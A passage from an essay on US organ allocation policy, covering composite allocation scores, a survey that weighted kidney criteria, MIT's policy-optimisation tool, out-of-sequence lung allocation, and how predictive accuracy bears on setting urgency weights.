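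The ten-year debate also barely covered geography. Median waits for a kidney were more than twice as long in some groups of states as in others, because organs went first to patients in fixed zones around the donor. In November 2017 Miriam Holman, a New York patient who urgently needed a lung, sued because lungs from nearby New Jersey could go to less urgent patients there, and the lung zones were abolished within days. The years of simulations had compared only the trade-offs on the committee's agenda, which didn't include zone boundaries.

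### Composite scores and the survey of kidney weights

In 2018 OPTN began replacing such boundaries, and its other hard categories, with composite scores for every organ, including the lung score described at the start. Under the old approach, a candidate just inside a circle around the donor hospital could rank above a much sicker one just outside it. A composite score can count distance gradually, but someone still has to decide how much weight distance gets relative to the other factors.

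OPTN asked the transplant community to compare eight criteria for allocating kidneys. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports the answers of 431 people. They compared the criteria in pairs, using descriptions of patients. For instance, they might have to choose between someone who can no longer have dialysis and someone who has waited 10 to 15 years. They also rated how strongly they preferred one to the other, from 1 (equally important) to 9 (extremely important).

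This method is called the analytic hierarchy process. Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as waiting time, that waiting time is three times as important as placement efficiency, and that urgency is six times as important as placement efficiency. Her answers are consistent, and they give weights of 0.6 for urgency, 0.3 for waiting time and 0.1 for placement efficiency. If she had said that urgency was nine times as important as placement efficiency, no weights would match all three answers, and the standard calculation would produce compromise weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08. Unlike the surveys of lay people on kidney exchange, which counted how often one patient was chosen over another, this method records how strongly each person favours one criterion over another.

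Urgency came first and placement efficiency last. The groups of respondents gave different weights, however, and many comparisons ended close to a tie.

The result also depends on how much each group's answers count. Staff at transplant hospitals made up 65% of the sample, patients 10% and the general public 1%. Larkin warned the committee that this was "not a public opinion survey" and included a version that weighted six groups equally. In that version, one member of the public had about as much influence as 65 hospital professionals. Neither version is neutral, and collecting more answers wouldn't show which version to use.

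The comments show how much the respondents' weights depended on beliefs about facts. One person opposed priority for urgency because doctors could game it. Another wanted to give nearby candidates no advantage and "fix the transportation logistics" instead. The first might change their answer after learning that gaming was rare, and the second after learning that faster transport was impossible. But a third wrote that someone who had once donated a kidney "wins every time", which sounds like a principle that no forecast would alter.

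Composite scores can also look more exact than they are. In Marketplace's *Who gets a kidney transplant?*, David Robinson, who wrote a book on the kidney reform, recalls that a data scientist at UNOS asked him how many decimal places the scores should have. The software could calculate 15, but a difference in the fifteenth place has no medical meaning, so ranking two patients by it breaks a tie arbitrarily. Robinson's first instinct was to use every digit, but the data scientists thought the choice was an ethical one that people outside their team should help make.

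### The MIT tool for comparing policies

Most people can't tell how giving placement efficiency a weight of 10% would affect patients. Researchers at MIT built a tool to show them, described in *Reshaping National Organ Allocation Policy*. It combines simulation, machine learning and optimisation to map the Pareto frontier of policies. A committee can start from the results it wants, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list without more flying, and look for weights that produce them.

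OPTN used the tool to design the lung policy that took effect on 9 March 2023. Simulations projected that the policy would cut deaths on the waiting list by about 20% compared with the previous one. People who disagree about weights could still support a new policy that cut deaths and did at least as well on everything else they cared about. The tool can narrow a dispute by finding such policies.

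Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues (2022) say in *Ethics-by-design* that it also helps people without technical training to form value judgements based on the relevant trade-offs. That seems right. A committee member who proposes a weight of 20% for children may lower it, without changing her values, after finding that a smaller weight gives them nearly all the access she wanted.

Faster simulation makes this kind of exploration practical. A committee may have to wait until its next meeting for the result of a six-hour run. If a run takes 15 seconds, members can try one another's proposals during the discussion, or test 1,440 policies in six hours. They would still have to decide which results to display, how much loss is acceptable for each group, and which point on the frontier to choose.

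The kidney committee followed these steps, according to OPTN (2025). It set goals for each criterion, used MIT's analysis to see how the weights would affect outcomes, and sent several optimised policies to a separate organisation for full modelling. As of that January 2025 update, nearly three years after the survey, the committee was still working towards a kidney score and had not finished the policy.

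### Lungs allocated out of sequence

In October 2025 HRSA reported preliminary analyses showing that out-of-sequence allocation of lungs had become more common, and that the rise correlated with the start of the 2023 lung policy. A lung is allocated out of sequence when the organisation placing it passes over candidates with higher scores, for instance because it fears that repeated refusals will leave the organ unused.

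A correlation doesn't show that the score caused out-of-sequence allocation. The rate ranged from 0% to 30% across the organisations that recover organs, although they all used the same score. Local practice must therefore explain part of the problem, and changing the score's weights might not fix that part.

OPTN's lung committee was already worried about access for patients with blood type O. On 30 October it discussed changing how the score rewards short distances. Its chair said preliminary simulations suggested that fewer organs might then go to children, people with type O blood and short candidates (OPTN, 2025). In November the committee voted unanimously against changing the points, according to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patients' organisation.

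The OPTN board raised the weight of placement efficiency from 10% to 15% anyway. A bulletin of 7 May 2026 cited OPTN's emergency action pathway, and the new score is now in effect.

Five points can change which candidate comes first. Suppose one candidate is close to the donor hospital and would survive the whole year without a transplant, while another gets no points for distance and is otherwise similar except in urgency. Under the old weights, the distant candidate came first if the model expected her to live less than about 97 days without a transplant. Under the new weights, with the same rating scales, she comes first only if the model expects her to live less than about 49 days.

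The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* objected that the board had taken points from categories such as height, antibodies and blood type. Those three did lose about 0.3 points each, but urgency and survival after transplant lost more, about 1.4 points each. The group's other complaints were about procedure. It said the board had acted without a public comment period beforehand and against its own experts. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups sent a joint letter asking OPTN to clarify whether it was using the emergency pathway. The foundation later campaigned for more than 500 public comments to get the policy reassessed and the "omitted clinical modeling" completed.

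If that modelling showed that the new weights would end out-of-sequence allocation without reducing anyone's access, most of the objections to them would lose their basis. The board would lose its reason for the change if the weights turned out to have no effect on the problem. The early simulations pointed to a mixed result, in which more lungs would go to patients in list order but children and type O patients would receive fewer. The board and the committee could accept that forecast and still disagree about whether the cut-off should be 97 days or 49.

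Out-of-sequence allocation also complicates optimising a score. A policy that looks best in a simulation may do worse if the people who place organs don't follow it, and a patient they pass over gains nothing from having been ranked first. So placement efficiency can support fairness as well as compete with it, contrary to what some of the critics assumed, but this doesn't establish how much weight it should have.

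### Predicting urgency more accurately

Suppose researchers develop a model that predicts which heart transplant candidates will die soon without a new heart, and its average AUC is 0.807, compared with 0.693 for the existing score. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to a randomly chosen patient who survives. Guessing would give 0.5, so this would be a large improvement.

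It would be a good reason to replace the old measure of urgency with the new one, because anyone who gives urgency some weight wants to identify the most urgent patients correctly. It might also justify giving urgency more weight if the committee had kept that weight low because the old score was unreliable.

But the AUC can't show that urgency should come before other criteria. Suppose the new model correctly gives one patient a 40% chance of dying within six weeks and another a 10% chance. With a transplant, the first would live three more years and the second 12. Two doctors could accept all four figures and still choose different patients, because one wants to save whoever is most likely to die soon and the other wants to add the most years of life.

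The AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. Halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, so it doesn't establish how many points a given risk should earn. The committee would need accurate probabilities as well as an accurate order, and it would then have to choose a curve like the one in the lung score to turn those probabilities into points.

### The limits of two cases

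Boston and the transplant network are unusual because they published so much and because people fought over the results. A district that adopted a timetable everyone liked would have left fewer records. The two cases therefore can't show how often optimisation leads to conflict, or what share of disagreements over objectives are about facts.

The two cases also don't let us separate the effect of the software from that of the procedure around it. The kidney reform involved public forums, published simulations and years of revision, while Boston announced its timetable the day after the vote. The stakes also differed, because Boston's families had settled routines to defend, whereas a transplant committee can't preserve every patient's position when new organs and candidates arrive every day.

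Many of the benefits in both cases were forecasts. The 20% fall in waiting-list deaths came from simulations. Boston never used its new timetable, so nobody knows whether the elementary pupils would have been exhausted, or whether their parents would have come to accept the new hours, as most parents surveyed in San Francisco seem to have done.
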